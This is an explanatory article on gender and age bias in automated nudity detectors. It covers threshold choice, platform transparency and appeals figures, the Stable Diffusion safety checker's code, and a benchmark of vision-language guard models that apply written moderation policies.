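According to the paper's text, LAION's detector flagged children more than any other age group, while the Stable Diffusion checker flagged young adults most. The paper's age table has these two results the other way round. The figures above follow the table, and the two detectors' names are probably swapped in the text.

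The Stable Diffusion checker was the only detector that flagged many pictures of children, 68 of 745. NSFW-CNN's highest rate was also for children, but it flagged only eight, too few to conclude that it flags children at a different rate from young adults. For all three detectors, many of the flagged children were babies in nappies or without clothes. Bare skin seems more likely than age to explain those flags, although Leu and colleagues say the cause is still unclear.

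LAION's detector flagged young adults ten times as often as children. The age table doesn't separate women from men, so the gender gap could explain some of this difference if a larger share of the young adults than of the children were female. The age labels are also less reliable than the gender labels. In the larger of Garcia and colleagues' two batches of labelled pictures, all three workers agreed on a person's gender 92.5 percent of the time, but on age only 48.8 percent of the time.

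### What the heat maps add

Leu and colleagues made heat maps to investigate which part of a picture caused a flag, since error rates can't show this. The maps colour each region by how much it contributed to the result. For NSFW-CNN they used Grad-CAM, which works from the network's internal signals. For the two CLIP-based detectors they used RISE, which hides random parts of the picture many times and records how the output changes. If the score tends to fall when the face is hidden, RISE colours the face as important.

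The maps for LAION's detector almost always marked the face as the important region. One flagged photograph showed a woman next to a man who was wearing much less, and the map centred on the woman's face. This is the audit's most direct evidence of a learned cue, because a detector that responded mainly to bare skin should have picked out the man.

The maps for NSFW-CNN highlighted women's faces too, along with hands and people eating. Leu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the detector associated open mouths with sex or was reacting to the amount of skin in close-up photographs. Women's faces mattered less for the Stable Diffusion checker. When it flagged a picture of someone eating, the map usually centred on the food rather than the mouth, which fits its false flags on sausages and donuts.

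These maps are limited evidence. Leu and colleagues describe examples from the flagged pictures but don't report how often each pattern occurred. A map also shows which part of a picture affected the detector's output, but not what about that part mattered. A face might matter because it is a woman's, because it is wearing makeup, or because of its expression, and hiding the face can't show which, since it removes all three at once.

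### Could the photographs explain the gap?

Mislabelled pornography is very unlikely to account for the whole gap between women and men. Some of the flagged pictures may have been explicit images that GCC's pornography filter missed, and Leu and colleagues mention that a few had a more sexual tone. But LAION's detector flagged about 748 of the GCC pictures of women, and about 720 of those would have to be explicit, despite the filter, to bring the false positive rate for women down to the rate for men.

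Suggestive pictures are a more plausible explanation. LAION counted "sexy" pictures as NSFW when it trained the early version of its detector. If it kept that rule for the later version, it intended some of the flags on swimwear or lingerie that the audit counted as mistakes. The rule for NSFW-CNN ignored the "sexy" score, which may partly explain why its rates were so much lower.

Women and men also appear in different kinds of photograph. Garcia and colleagues found that 42.8 percent of the women labelled in GCC were posing, compared with 21 percent of the men. They found that 5.1 percent of the women were playing sport, compared with 26.9 percent of the men. If posing triggers detectors, even a detector that doesn't respond to gender will flag women more often.

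A short calculation can limit how much this matters. Suppose a detector flags posed pictures at rate $a$ and all others at rate $b$, whoever is in them. The ratio of women's flags to men's would then be

$$\frac{0.428a + 0.572b}{0.21a + 0.79b} \leq \frac{0.428}{0.21} \approx 2.0$$

The difference in posing could therefore make the rate for women at most twice the rate for men, but with LAION's detector it was 28 times as high. The limit of two is approximate because the percentages describe people, not pictures. It also treats all posing as alike, although a picture of a woman posing in a bikini is very different from one of a man posing in a suit.

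Other differences are harder to rule out. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a program to predict a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture, such as a skirt or a tennis racket. It was right 81 percent of the time on the labelled GCC pictures and 76 percent on MSCOCO, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Another program, which used only the background with the person blacked out, was right 66 percent of the time on GCC and 61 percent on MSCOCO. Nakashima and Garcia, two of the audit's three authors, also worked on this study.

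Hirota and colleagues then tested whether these differences affect measurements of gender bias. They asked vision-language models questions such as whether the person in a picture was selfish, and compared the answers for women and men. Hiding 10 percent of the objects changed one model's measured gap by about 20 percent on average. They didn't test NSFW detectors. A change of that size would leave most of a 28-fold difference, but the audit's exact figures probably reflect clothes and settings as well as gender.

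A cleaner test would change only the person's gender. The Guardian's photographs of one man with and without a bra changed little else, but they tested clothing rather than gender. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make front-facing pictures of women and men from otherwise identical prompts. A detector from the same family as NSFW-CNN flagged the women more often, but the generator had also given them more visible shoulders and cleavage, so the result doesn't separate gender from exposed skin. Nudes in art offer a partial check because both sexes are undressed. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) found that two of three detectors wrongly flagged female figures more often.

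Researchers can at least measure exposed skin separately. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured it in generated pictures that they adjusted to score better with PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people will prefer. The share flagged as NSFW rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Visible skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men, so the extra flags partly reflected a real change in the pictures. Comparing women and men with similar amounts of visible skin in the GCC photographs would make the audit much more informative.

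### Newer detectors on the same photographs

In *Architecture Matters*, Zawadzka and Głomb (2026) reused the labelled GCC pictures to compare older detectors with vision-language models that give written reasons for their decisions. Two models were stricter with pictures of men, while two others removed more pictures of women. The models that gave reasons weren't consistently fairer.

This result weakens the idea that the photographs alone produced the original gap. All the models were tested on the same collection, so if its pictures of women were more sexual, every model should flag women more often. However, the models may detect different kinds of harm. A model that also detects violence could flag more men if more of the men's pictures contain weapons or fighting. The result is still good evidence against assuming that every detector is biased against women, or that a newer one has fixed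 the problem.

### Misses by the same detectors

Leu and colleagues didn't measure misses, but a learned cue that gets pictures of women wrongly blocked could also cause a detector to miss explicit pictures of men. Suppose the simple detector from earlier also gives explicit nudity a weight of 4. With a threshold of 0.7, it would block an explicit picture of a woman, which scores 0.95, but allow one of a man, which scores only 0.50.

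A detector can also have a small gender gap and still be inaccurate. The Stable Diffusion checker had the smallest gaps relative to its error rates, but in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) its labels matched human judgements on only 59 percent of 400 generated images, compared with 89 percent for OpenAI's moderation model.

A detector with that figure could still miss harmful images often, since it can agree with people on most images by getting the safe ones right. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), 98 percent of the OpenAI model's flags for sexually explicit images were correct, but it found only 30 percent of the explicit images.

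Detectors can harm women by missing violence as well as by wrongly flagging their pictures. *What counts as harm?* (2026) tested commercial image detectors on 100 thumbnails from online pornography. The detectors flagged guns as violent but missed acts such as strangulation.

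## The threshold: how a score becomes a decision

The false positive rates that Leu and colleagues reported depend on their thresholds. If they had flagged every photograph that scored above 0.5 instead of 0.7, NSFW-CNN and LAION's detector would have flagged at least as many, and the gaps between women and men could have changed. Moving a threshold needs no new training pictures or labels, so it is the easiest setting to change when users complain.

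Suppose a detector gives harmless pictures an average score of 0.30 in group A and 0.42 in group B. In both groups, the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 0.15, so about two-thirds of them lie within 0.15 of the average. Harmful pictures average 0.80 in both groups, with the same spread. These numbers are invented to show the pattern, and the normal distribution is a simplification, since a real detector's scores can't go above 1.

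| Threshold | Harmless pictures of A flagged | Harmless pictures of B flagged | Gap in percentage points | B's rate divided by A's | Harmful pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.5 | 13 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.7 | 8 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 2.3% | 11.5% | 9.2 | 5 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 29.7% | 20.6 | 3.3 | 2% |

An operator who lowers the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches nearly all the harmful pictures but also flags almost a third of group B's harmless ones.

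In the table, the gap between the groups also grows from 2.7 to 20.6 percentage points while the ratio shrinks from 8 to 3.3, so two people can disagree about whether the same detector became more biased. The gap and the ratio can also lead to different conclusions about real detectors. On the GCC photographs, NSFW-CNN flagged women 5.9 times as often as men, while the Stable Diffusion checker flagged them only 1.3 times as often. Yet the checker had the larger gap, 1.4 percentage points against 1.0, because it flagged more people overall.

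The percentage-point gap between groups' flag rates better shows how many extra people a filter blocks, while the ratio of those rates better shows that a detector responds to a group at all, because it stays large even when flags are rare. Readers can calculate both if an audit reports each group's rate and the threshold.

A very small gap can also be a bad sign. In the invented example, the gap is widest at a threshold of 0.36 and narrows as the threshold falls further, because a detector that flags nearly everything treats both groups alike. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) found the same problem in data on criminal defendants and borrowers, where extreme thresholds made the measured unfairness trivially low because the classifiers gave almost everyone the same answer.

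### Putting a price on each mistake

To choose a threshold, an operator has to decide how bad a false flag is compared with a miss. Suppose the score $p$ is the true probability that a picture is harmful, a false flag costs $c_F$ and a miss costs $c_M$. Flagging the picture has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,c_F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,c_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > t = \frac{c_F}{c_F + c_M}$$

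If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold should be 0.5, as *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* notes, but they seldom are. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives the example of cancer screening, where a miss can delay treatment but a false alarm may only lead to another check. The same reasoning favours a low threshold for a detector of child sexual abuse material, such as OpenAI's, if a person reviews the flags.

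The formula can also be used to work out from a threshold how bad one error is judged to be relative to the other. A threshold of 0.7 implies that a false flag is 2.3 times as bad as a miss. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 used a cutoff of 0.1 on LAION's detector when they filtered training pictures, which implies that a miss is nine times as bad as a false flag. Every threshold implies such a ratio, though probably few operators choose their thresholds by naming one.

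All this assumes that the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the pictures scoring 0.7 are harmful. Developers often can't check this. The performance figures in OpenAI's guide to its free moderation model, for example, are averages over all possible thresholds, so a developer who wants to know how many harmless photographs a threshold of 0.7 would block has to test it.

Platforms' published figures rarely show the trade-off clearly either. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would try to make fewer wrongful removals, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) says weekly mistakes in the US fell by more than 75 percent. Over the same year, Meta cut the volume of moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 percent, according to research by the Danish organisation Digitalt Ansvar cited in Uddannelses- og Forskningsministeriet's *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed*.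 A company that removes far less will make fewer wrongful removals even if its detectors are no better. But Meta changed its rules as well as its enforcement, and the two figures cover different regions, so they can't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

The evidence on misses is also unclear. Nudity rose from 0.06–0.07 percent of what people saw on Instagram to 0.09–0.11 percent in late 2025. A more lenient filter would be expected to cause such a rise, but Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes it to changes in how reviewers label the samples.

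### When harmful pictures are rare

Suppose people upload a million pictures, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a detector has 95 percent recall and a 1 percent false positive rate. It correctly flags 950 pictures and wrongly flags 9,990. Its precision is under 9 percent, so a reviewer checking the flagged pictures would find about ten harmless ones for every harmful one.

Precision, recall and the false positive rate are linked through the share of pictures that are harmful, $\pi$:

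$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times \text{recall}$$

To reach 90 percent precision with the same recall, the detector could flag only about one in 9,500 harmless pictures. None of the detectors in Leu and colleagues' audit came close to that rate on pictures of people overall. Even NSFW-CNN's rate of 0.21 percent for men in GCC would produce about 2,100 wrong flags in this example, more than twice the number of harmful pictures.

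One in a thousand is a realistic figure. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts adult nudity on Facebook at 0.07 to 0.08 percent in the second quarter of 2026, down from 0.10 to 0.11 percent two quarters earlier. Meta credits the fall to language models that closed gaps in its enforcement. These percentages describe what remains after removals, so the share among new uploads is probably higher.

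A score can also mislead when harmful pictures are rare. LAION's early training collection was about 40 percent NSFW. Suppose a detector is perfectly calibrated on a collection like that and gives a picture 0.7. The odds that the picture is NSFW are then 7 to 3, which is 3.5 times the odds of 2 to 3 for a random picture in the collection. On a site where 1 picture in 1,000 is NSFW, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 3.5 gives a probability of only about 0.35 percent. The calculation assumes that NSFW pictures look the same in both places, and that other pictures do too. That is never quite true, but a score of 0.7 still doesn't mean a 70 percent chance on every site.

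A platform can avoid this mistake by testing on its own uploads. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), the company first runs a new detector without letting it act. The detector logs what it would have done, and reviewers check those decisions against current posts.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is close to useless here. The detector in the example is 99.0 percent accurate, but one that never flags anything would be 99.9 percent accurate. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects figures from eight platforms' reports for the second half of 2025, the first EU transparency reports to use a common format. Facebook reported 100 percent accuracy, 96 percent precision and 52 percent recall for its automated moderation. YouTube reported 98.9 percent accuracy and 0.15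 percent recall for users' posts. These figures cover every kind of violation, in text as well as pictures.

The platforms also seem to have tested on very different mixtures of violating and permitted content, so ranking them by their reported figures would tell a reader very little. Pinterest reported 92 percent accuracy, 96 percent precision and 93 percent recall. If all three came from one test, roughly three-quarters of the test items must have broken the rules, so the test can't have been a random sample of what people post. Snapchat's figures of 84 percent accuracy, 94 percent precision and 95 percent recall can't all come from one test, because any test with that precision and recall would show an accuracy of at least 88 percent.

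The same mistakes can sound common or rare depending on the denominator. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one in ten of the items it removed was removed by mistake, and these mistakes made up less than one in 1,000 of all the content people produced. People produced hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and 0.1 percent of 200 billion is 200 million. By mid-2026 Meta's precision was about 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram. Social Media Today reports that TikTok found 97.6 percent of its automated decisions correct in late 2025. None of these figures is specific to nudity or photographs.

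### The safety checker in Stable Diffusion

Some detectors use many thresholds to decide on a single flag. The safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion is a good example because Hugging Face (2023), a company that distributes open AI models, has published the checker's code.

The checker compares CLIP's numbers for a finished picture, $u$, with 17 stored concepts. Each concept is also a list of numbers, $v_k$, and has its own threshold, $t_k$. The checker also compares $u$ with three "special care" concepts, which have thresholds too. This explains why Leu and colleagues counted 17 concepts while Qu and colleagues counted 20. For each of the 17, the checker computes

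$$s_k = \cos(u, v_k) - t_k + a$$

where $a$ is normally 0 but becomes 0.01 if the picture matches any special care concept. If even one $s_k$ is above 0, the checker flags the picture. A special care match can't block a picture by itself, but it makes all 17 thresholds slightly easier to cross.

Suppose one concept has a threshold of 0.200 and a picture's similarity to it is 0.195. The result is −0.005, and the picture passes. If the picture also matches a special care concept, the result is +0.005 and the user gets a black square. (The real thresholds are in a separate file of model weights.)

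The concepts are lists of numbers rather than words, so we can't tell from the code what they stand for. If the special care concepts describe children, as the name might suggest, the checker would be stricter with pictures of children. That would fit the audit, in which the checker flagged children more often than any other age group.

The checker flags a picture if it matches any one of 17 concepts, so adding a concept can never reduce the number of flags. It flagged 1.12 percent of the audit's pictures without people. If the concepts produced mistakes independently, each would have to wrongly match only 0.07 percent of pictures to produce that total. Related concepts probably make mistakes on the same pictures, so the true rates for single concepts may be higher.

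Operators can make the whole checker stricter by raising the starting value of $a$ above 0. According to a comment in the code, this comes "at the cost of increasing the possibility of filtering benign images". The adjustment applies equally to every concept, so it can't fix a single bad one. To stop the checker from flagging donuts, an operator would need to find the concept responsible and raise only that concept's threshold.

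Small programming choices can decide borderline cases. The code has two versions of the calculation, one for ordinary use and one for ONNX, a format that helps models run on different systems. Only the ordinary version rounds each result to three decimal places, so it passes a picture that exceeds a threshold by 0.0004, while the ONNX version turns that picture black.

Users don't see this process. In *Some notes on the Stable Diffusion safety filter*, Boykis (2022) describes asking for a picture of dolphins and getting a black square, with a message suggesting a different prompt or seed (the random number from which the generator starts). The checker calculates a score for every concept but passes on only the yes-or-no result, so Boykis could only guess which concept the dolphins had matched.

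### One score, several actions

Meta's systems can take no action on a post, demote it so that fewer people see it, remove it, or send it to a human reviewer, depending partly on how likely the post is to break the rules. Facebook also limits what people can earn from some posts. It did so automatically for 248,659 "sexual or suggestive" items in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Meta's Facebook transparency report (2025).

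Each action needs its own threshold, because demotion prevents less harm than removal but also does less damage when it is a mistake. Suppose leaving up a harmful picture does 10 units of harm. Removing it prevents all of that harm, but removing a harmless picture does 30 units. Demoting a harmful picture prevents half the harm, and demoting a harmless one does 2 units. If removal is the only option, the threshold formula gives 30/(30 + 10), or 0.75. If demotion is also available, the policy that does the least harm on average is to demote pictures that score between 0.29 and 0.85 and remove those above 0.85.

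Adding a mild action thus protects harmless pictures scoring between 0.75 and 0.85 from removal. But the platform now applies the mild action to pictures scoring between 0.29 and 0.75, which it would otherwise have left alone, and there may be far more of those. A platform could truthfully report fewer wrongful removals while limiting the reach of many more harmless pictures.

Platforms can also restrict an image to adults instead of removing it. A Czech photographer posted an artistic nude with both nipples blurred, and Facebook took it down. The photographer complained to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Appeals Centre Europe recommended restoring the photograph for adults only, which Meta's rules allowed. Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the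 complaint.

### What appeals correct

The Digital Services Act requires platforms to report how many decisions users challenge and how many the platforms reverse. Meta's figures for adult nudity and sexual activity in the EU from January to June 2025 are below.

| | Actions | Complaints | Reversals | Reversals per 100 complaints | Reversals per 100 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, removals | 2,884,181 | 396,344 | 218,366 | 55 | 7.6 |
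| Instagram, removals | 1,702,347 | 364,143 | 215,448 | 59 | 12.7 |
| Facebook, demotions | 496,991 | 86,405 | 48,668 | 56 | 9.8 |
| Instagram, demotions | 1,849,505 | 489 | 258 | 53 | 0.01 |

Automation accounted for more than 90 percent of the removals on both sites, and for all the demotions. People who complained about a nudity removal won more than half the time. For removals of all kinds, complainants won 35 percent of the time on Facebook and 37 percent on Instagram, and for hateful conduct the rates were 12 and 16 percent. The European Commission puts the reversal rate at 30 percent for 165 million appealed decisions across all platforms. Nudity removals at Meta therefore look unusually error-prone, at least among those that people contest.

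A reversal rate isn't an error rate. People with a good case are more likely to complain, so we can't infer that 59 percent of all Instagram's nudity removals were mistakes. But many people never complain, so 12.7 percent is probably too low an estimate of the error rate. Meta adds that some reversals aren't corrections of errors, and that some complaints and reversals relate to actions from earlier periods. Even with those caveats, 12.7 percent is well above the 4.1 percent of automated actions of all kinds, on Facebook and Instagram together, that Meta later reversed, which shows that a platform's overall reversal rate can be much lower than its rate for nudity.

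The table shows that Instagram demoted nearly four times as many posts for nudity as Facebook did, but received only 489 complaints about those demotions, while Facebook received 86,405. Instagram's users complained about removals more often than Facebook's did, so they are unlikely to be that much more tolerant of demotions. Perhaps far fewer of them learned of the demotion or found the complaint form, though Meta gives no reason. About half of the Instagram complaints succeeded. When users don't know about a demotion, outsiders can only look for it indirectly, as The Guardian did when it posted pictures on LinkedIn and compared how many people saw them.

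Speed matters too, because most posts get their audience early. Meta's median time to decide a complaint of any kind was 0.9 hours, while Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. The Centre reviewed 229 nudity removals between April 2025 and March 2026 and disagreed with the platform in 111 (48 percent), but its decisions aren't binding. In about two-thirds of its removal cases of all kinds, the platform didn't supply the content, so the Centre found for the user without seeing it.

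Appeals do much less to correct misses, because a person has to see a harmful picture, report it, have the report refused and then object. Instagram received 514,515 such objections about posts of all kinds and removed the post in 7.7 percent of cases. Appeals Centre Europe decided only 18 cases about nudity that a platform had left up, and sided with the user in 11. A company that tuned its thresholds to appeals alone would hear far more from people whose pictures it blocked than from people harmed by pictures it missed, so it would tend to raise the thresholds.

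### Separate thresholds for groups and settings

If one threshold produces unequal results, an operator could set a different one for each group. In the invented example, thresholds of 0.70 for group A and 0.82 for group B would flag 0.4 percent of the harmless pictures of each group. But the detector would then catch 75 percent of the harmful pictures of group A and only 45 percent of the harmful pictures of group B.

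This loss depends on the example's assumption that harmful pictures of both groups average 0.80. A learned cue could also raise the scores of harmful pictures. If the detector added 0.12 to every picture of group B, harmful ones would average 0.92, and a threshold of 0.82 would catch 75 percent of them, the same as for group A, because the separate threshold would cancel the cue. Leu and colleagues tested only harmless pictures, so we can't tell from their audit which situation applies to women and men.

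An operator also has to decide which measure to make equal across groups. *What You Train Is What You Get* (2026), a study of detectors for faked voices, set separate thresholds for women and men in several ways, including to equalise false positives, recall or the share of recordings flagged. In general, no pair of thresholds equalises all three. Part of the reason is the link between precision and the false positive rate. If explicit pictures make up a larger share of the pictures of women on a site than of the pictures of men, a detector with equal precision and recall for both must have a higher false positive rate for women.

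Which error rate to equalize should depend on what happens after a flag. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that equal miss rates may matter most when a flag only triggers a second look, while equal false positive rates matter most when a flag leads to detention. By the same logic, a platform that sends flagged images to reviewers could aim for equal miss rates, and one that closes accounts automatically should give more weight to equal false positive rates.

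Equalizing false positive rates can also make people worse off. In a worked example from the same source, a common threshold of 0.50 gives one group a false positive rate of 26.7 percent and the other 9.3 percent. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 raises its rate to 26.9 percent, almost equal to the first group's. The detector then misses far fewer true cases in the second group, but nobody in the first group is better off. A platform could close its gender gap in the same way by blocking more harmless pictures of men. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* suggests tolerating small differences, such as 5 percent, which would leave an operator more room to keep errors low.

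In practice, it is hard to know which group's threshold to use. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) sets thresholds by group to help the group with the lowest accuracy, but its method needs each person's group label whenever the detector runs. A photo platform would have to guess gender or skin tone from appearance, get some people wrong, and assign non-binary people to a category that doesn't fit. Pictures of several people are harder still, and only about 59 percent of the labelled GCC pictures showed people of a single perceived gender. As an alternative, the deepfake study uses software to sort similar faces into clusters and sets a threshold for each cluster. This avoids naming the groups, but the platform would still treat people differently because of their faces.

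Using different cutoffs for different groups also raises a legal problem. *Beyond Synthetic Augmentation* (2025) argues for separate cutoffs in lending, where they improved results for the worst-served group in its tests, and cites the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a reason to fix unequal errors. But the same act forbids lenders to discriminate by sex, and different cutoffs for women and men look very much like discrimination. Since 1991, US law has also barred employers from using different cutoff scores by race or sex on employment tests. These rules weren't written for photo filters, so it is unclear how a court would treat a filter with separate cutoffs. In the EU, data protection law puts extra limits on processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, which could make cutoffs by perceived skin tone harder to defend than cutoffs by gender.

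Thresholds that depend on where a picture is posted avoid most of these objections. A breastfeeding support forum can use a higher threshold for nudity than a children's app without guessing anything about the people in the pictures. False flags do more damage on the forum, so the cost formula gives it a higher threshold. Pornography may also make up a smaller share of the pictures of bare breasts there, which would make the same score weaker evidence of pornography. The forum would need moderators to watch for people who exploit the more lenient filter, and the higher threshold would not help a mother who posts a breastfeeding photograph on her own page instead.

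## Detectors that read a written policy

Raising a detector's threshold to allow a breastfeeding photograph also allows every other picture with the same score. A written exemption could allow only breastfeeding photographs, if the detector can apply it. Detectors built on vision-language models are meant to do this by reading the operator's rules along with each picture. The operator can add "except breastfeeding" to the rules, and the change applies from the next upload, without a new label or retraining.

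### Triggers and exemptions

Song and colleagues, who made PolicyShiftGuard, separate describing a picture from deciding whether to block it. They describe each picture with yes-or-no attributes. Attributes called triggers can count against the picture, such as exposed genitals or female nipples, swimwear, or a sexually suggestive pose. Others, called exemptions, can excuse it. Their nudity category has three exemptions: artistic context, medical or educational use, and nudity that belongs to a custom or a sport such as sumo.

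Each policy combines these attributes into a rule. The general policy for social media blocks a picture whenever this expression is true:

$$\text{minor} \lor \text{gear} \lor \text{suggestive} \lor \text{tissue} \lor \bigl(\text{exposed} \land \lnot(\text{art} \lor \text{custom})\bigr)$$

The symbols $\lor$, $\land$ and $\lnot$ mean "or", "and" and "not". "Minor" stands for the sexualisation of a child, "gear" for sex toys or fetish equipment, and "tissue" for disturbing wounds or organs. Only "exposed" has exemptions, so the policy allows a nude in an oil painting but blocks the painting if the nude is holding a whip.

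A health leaflet might include a drawing of a woman checking her breast for lumps, with a nipple visible. For this drawing, "exposed" and "medical" are true and every other attribute is false. The general policy blocks it because its rule allows exposed nipples only in art and custom. The policy for medical reference sites allows it because the corresponding condition is "exposed and not medical". The table applies all five of the benchmark's nudity rules to this drawing and three other pictures, assuming that they contain no other triggers.

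| Policy | Medical drawing, nipple visible | Male sumo wrestler | Bare-breasted woman in customary dress | Breastfeeding, nipple visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General social media | Block | Allow | Allow | Block |
| Strict family-safe | Block | Block | Block | Block |
| Medical and educational | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |
| Lingerie shop | Block | Allow | Block | Block |
| Creative community | Allow | Allow | Block | Block |

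Male chests aren't a trigger, so four of the policies give no grounds for blocking the wrestler. The family-safe policy blocks him because it makes "custom" a trigger instead of an exemption.

All five rules block the breastfeeding photograph. Song and colleagues define no attribute for breastfeeding, so their rules can exempt the photograph only if an annotator decides that it is educational. The "minor" trigger also includes child nudity, so a naked newborn could set off the most serious trigger in the category.

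The policies show how easy it is to write an exemption badly. Each has a plain-language description as well as a rule. The general policy's description lists medical content as allowed, but its rule blocks the leaflet drawing. The description for creative communities lists customary nudity as allowed, but the rule blocks the image of the woman in customary dress. Song and colleagues mark answers by the rule, so a model that relied on the list of allowed content would lose points. A platform could make the same mistake if it listed its prohibitions and exceptions separately without saying which takes priority.

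PolicyShiftGuard blocks a picture that breaks the policy for any of seven kinds of risk, so a picture that passes the nudity rule can still be blocked. For example, if the leaflet drawing has a clinic's phone number printed underneath, PolicyShiftGuard blocks it under the privacy policy for social media.

### The same picture under different rules

Song and colleagues wrote 2,000 questions about 265 pictures to test whether models follow the rules they are given. Each picture appears with seven or eight sets of policies on average, and nearly every picture is allowed under some and blocked under others. Three vision-language models determined each picture's attributes by majority vote, and software then applied the rules to those attributes to get the right answers. People who checked these answers judged 95 percent reasonable. People who answered the questions themselves got 88 to 90 percent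 right, so the task is fairly hard even for humans.

The main measure is the Policy Shift Score, or flip score. For one picture $x$ and one kind of risk $c$, let $\mathcal{F}$ be all the pairs of questions whose right answers differ. If $y$ is the right answer and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer, the picture's score is

$$s_{x,c} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{F}|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal{F}} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i]\,\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_j = y_j]$$

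where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The overall flip score is the average over all pictures and kinds of risk. A model gets credit only if it allows the picture under the lenient policy and also blocks it under the strict one. A model that blocks everything scores 0, while one that answers by coin flip scores 25 percent on average.

Half of the questions use 12 policies that PolicyShiftGuard never saw in training. These are the better test of whether operators can change the rules without retraining. Song and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but exactly half of these questions have "allow" as the right answer, so anyone can work the rates out from accuracy $A$ and $F_1$:

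$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1(1-A)}{1-F_1}, \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \text{recall} + 1 - 2A$$

The last two columns below come from this calculation. They are approximate, since some models gave a few answers in an unreadable format.

| Model | F1 | Flip score | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking everything | 0.67 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 25% | 50% | 50% |
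| Llama Guard 4 | 0.10 | 1% | 5% | 4% |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL | 0.40 | 2% | 32% | 30% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 0.55 | 2% | 58% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.27 | 12% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 48% | 43% | 5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.74 | 56% | 62% | 6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 0.67 | 70% | 61% | 21% |

Llama Guard 4, SafeGuard-VL-RL and GuardReasoner-VL-3B are specialised safety models, but their flip scores are far below what random guessing would score. They usually gave the same answer about a picture whatever the policy was, which GuardReasoner-VL-3B's F1 of 0.55 does not show.

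PolicyShiftGuard has the highest flip score, but it wrongly blocked about 21 percent of the permitted pictures, compared with 5 or 6 percent for GPT-5.4 and Gemini. Someone worried mainly about over-filtering might reasonably prefer Gemini, which caught about as many forbidden pictures as PolicyShiftGuard. However, Gemini took about six seconds per picture, while PolicyShiftGuard took about a sixth of a second. Song and colleagues chose pictures close to the boundaries between policies, so all of these models would probably block a much smaller share of ordinary photographs.

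One of the unfamiliar policies, written for a bank's identity check, blocks every picture that does *not* show an identity document or bank card. PolicyShiftGuard was right on only 15 percent of the privacy questions that used this policy, while Gemini was right on 92 percent. PolicyShiftGuard had learned in training to treat identity documents as a reason to block, and it apparently still applied that rule when the policy reversed it.

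### Do models follow exemptions?

The flip scores don't measure this directly, because Song and colleagues don't separate two kinds of flip. A picture's right answer can change because a policy adds an exemption or because it adds a trigger. For example, the general policy allows a bikini and the family-safe policy blocks it, with no exemption involved.

The nudity results are more relevant, but they also don't show how often PolicyShiftGuard wrongly blocked permitted pictures. On the familiar nudity policies, it was right 93 percent of the time. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, blocked about 97 percent of all pictures in that half of the test and was still right on 82 percent of the nudity questions, so "block" must have been the right answer to roughly five in six of them. That leaves about 67 of the 386 nudity questions where the picture was permitted. PolicyShiftGuard made about 26 mistakes.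 Depending on how many of these were wrong blocks rather than misses, it blocked anywhere from none to nearly 40 percent of the permitted pictures.

The half of the test that uses unfamiliar policies provides even less evidence about nudity, because its only nudity policy is the medical one. PolicyShiftGuard scored 95.5 percent on that policy, but this is weak evidence that it applies the medical exemption. The small model Qwen3.5-2B scored 96.8 percent without correctly blocking a single picture in that half of the test, so nearly all the nudity questions there must have had "allow" as the right answer.

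The training results are more encouraging. In the last stage of training, Song and colleagues showed PolicyShiftGuard 1,908 pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair had the same picture, but one had a policy that blocks it ($q^+$) and the other a policy that allows it ($q^-$). They added this penalty to the usual training objective:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{block} \mid q^+) - s(\text{block} \mid q^-)\,]\bigr)$$

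Here $s$ is the model's score for the answer "block" and $m$ is a fixed margin. The penalty is zero only when the score is at least $m$ higher under the blocking policy. Since the picture is identical in both cases, the model can only produce this difference by using the text. Without the penalty, average F1 over familiar and unfamiliar policies fell from 0.77 to 0.59. This last stage raised the flip score on unfamiliar policies from 58 to 70 percent, but lowered it on familiar ones from 83 to 74 percent.

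### A rule that allows breastfeeding

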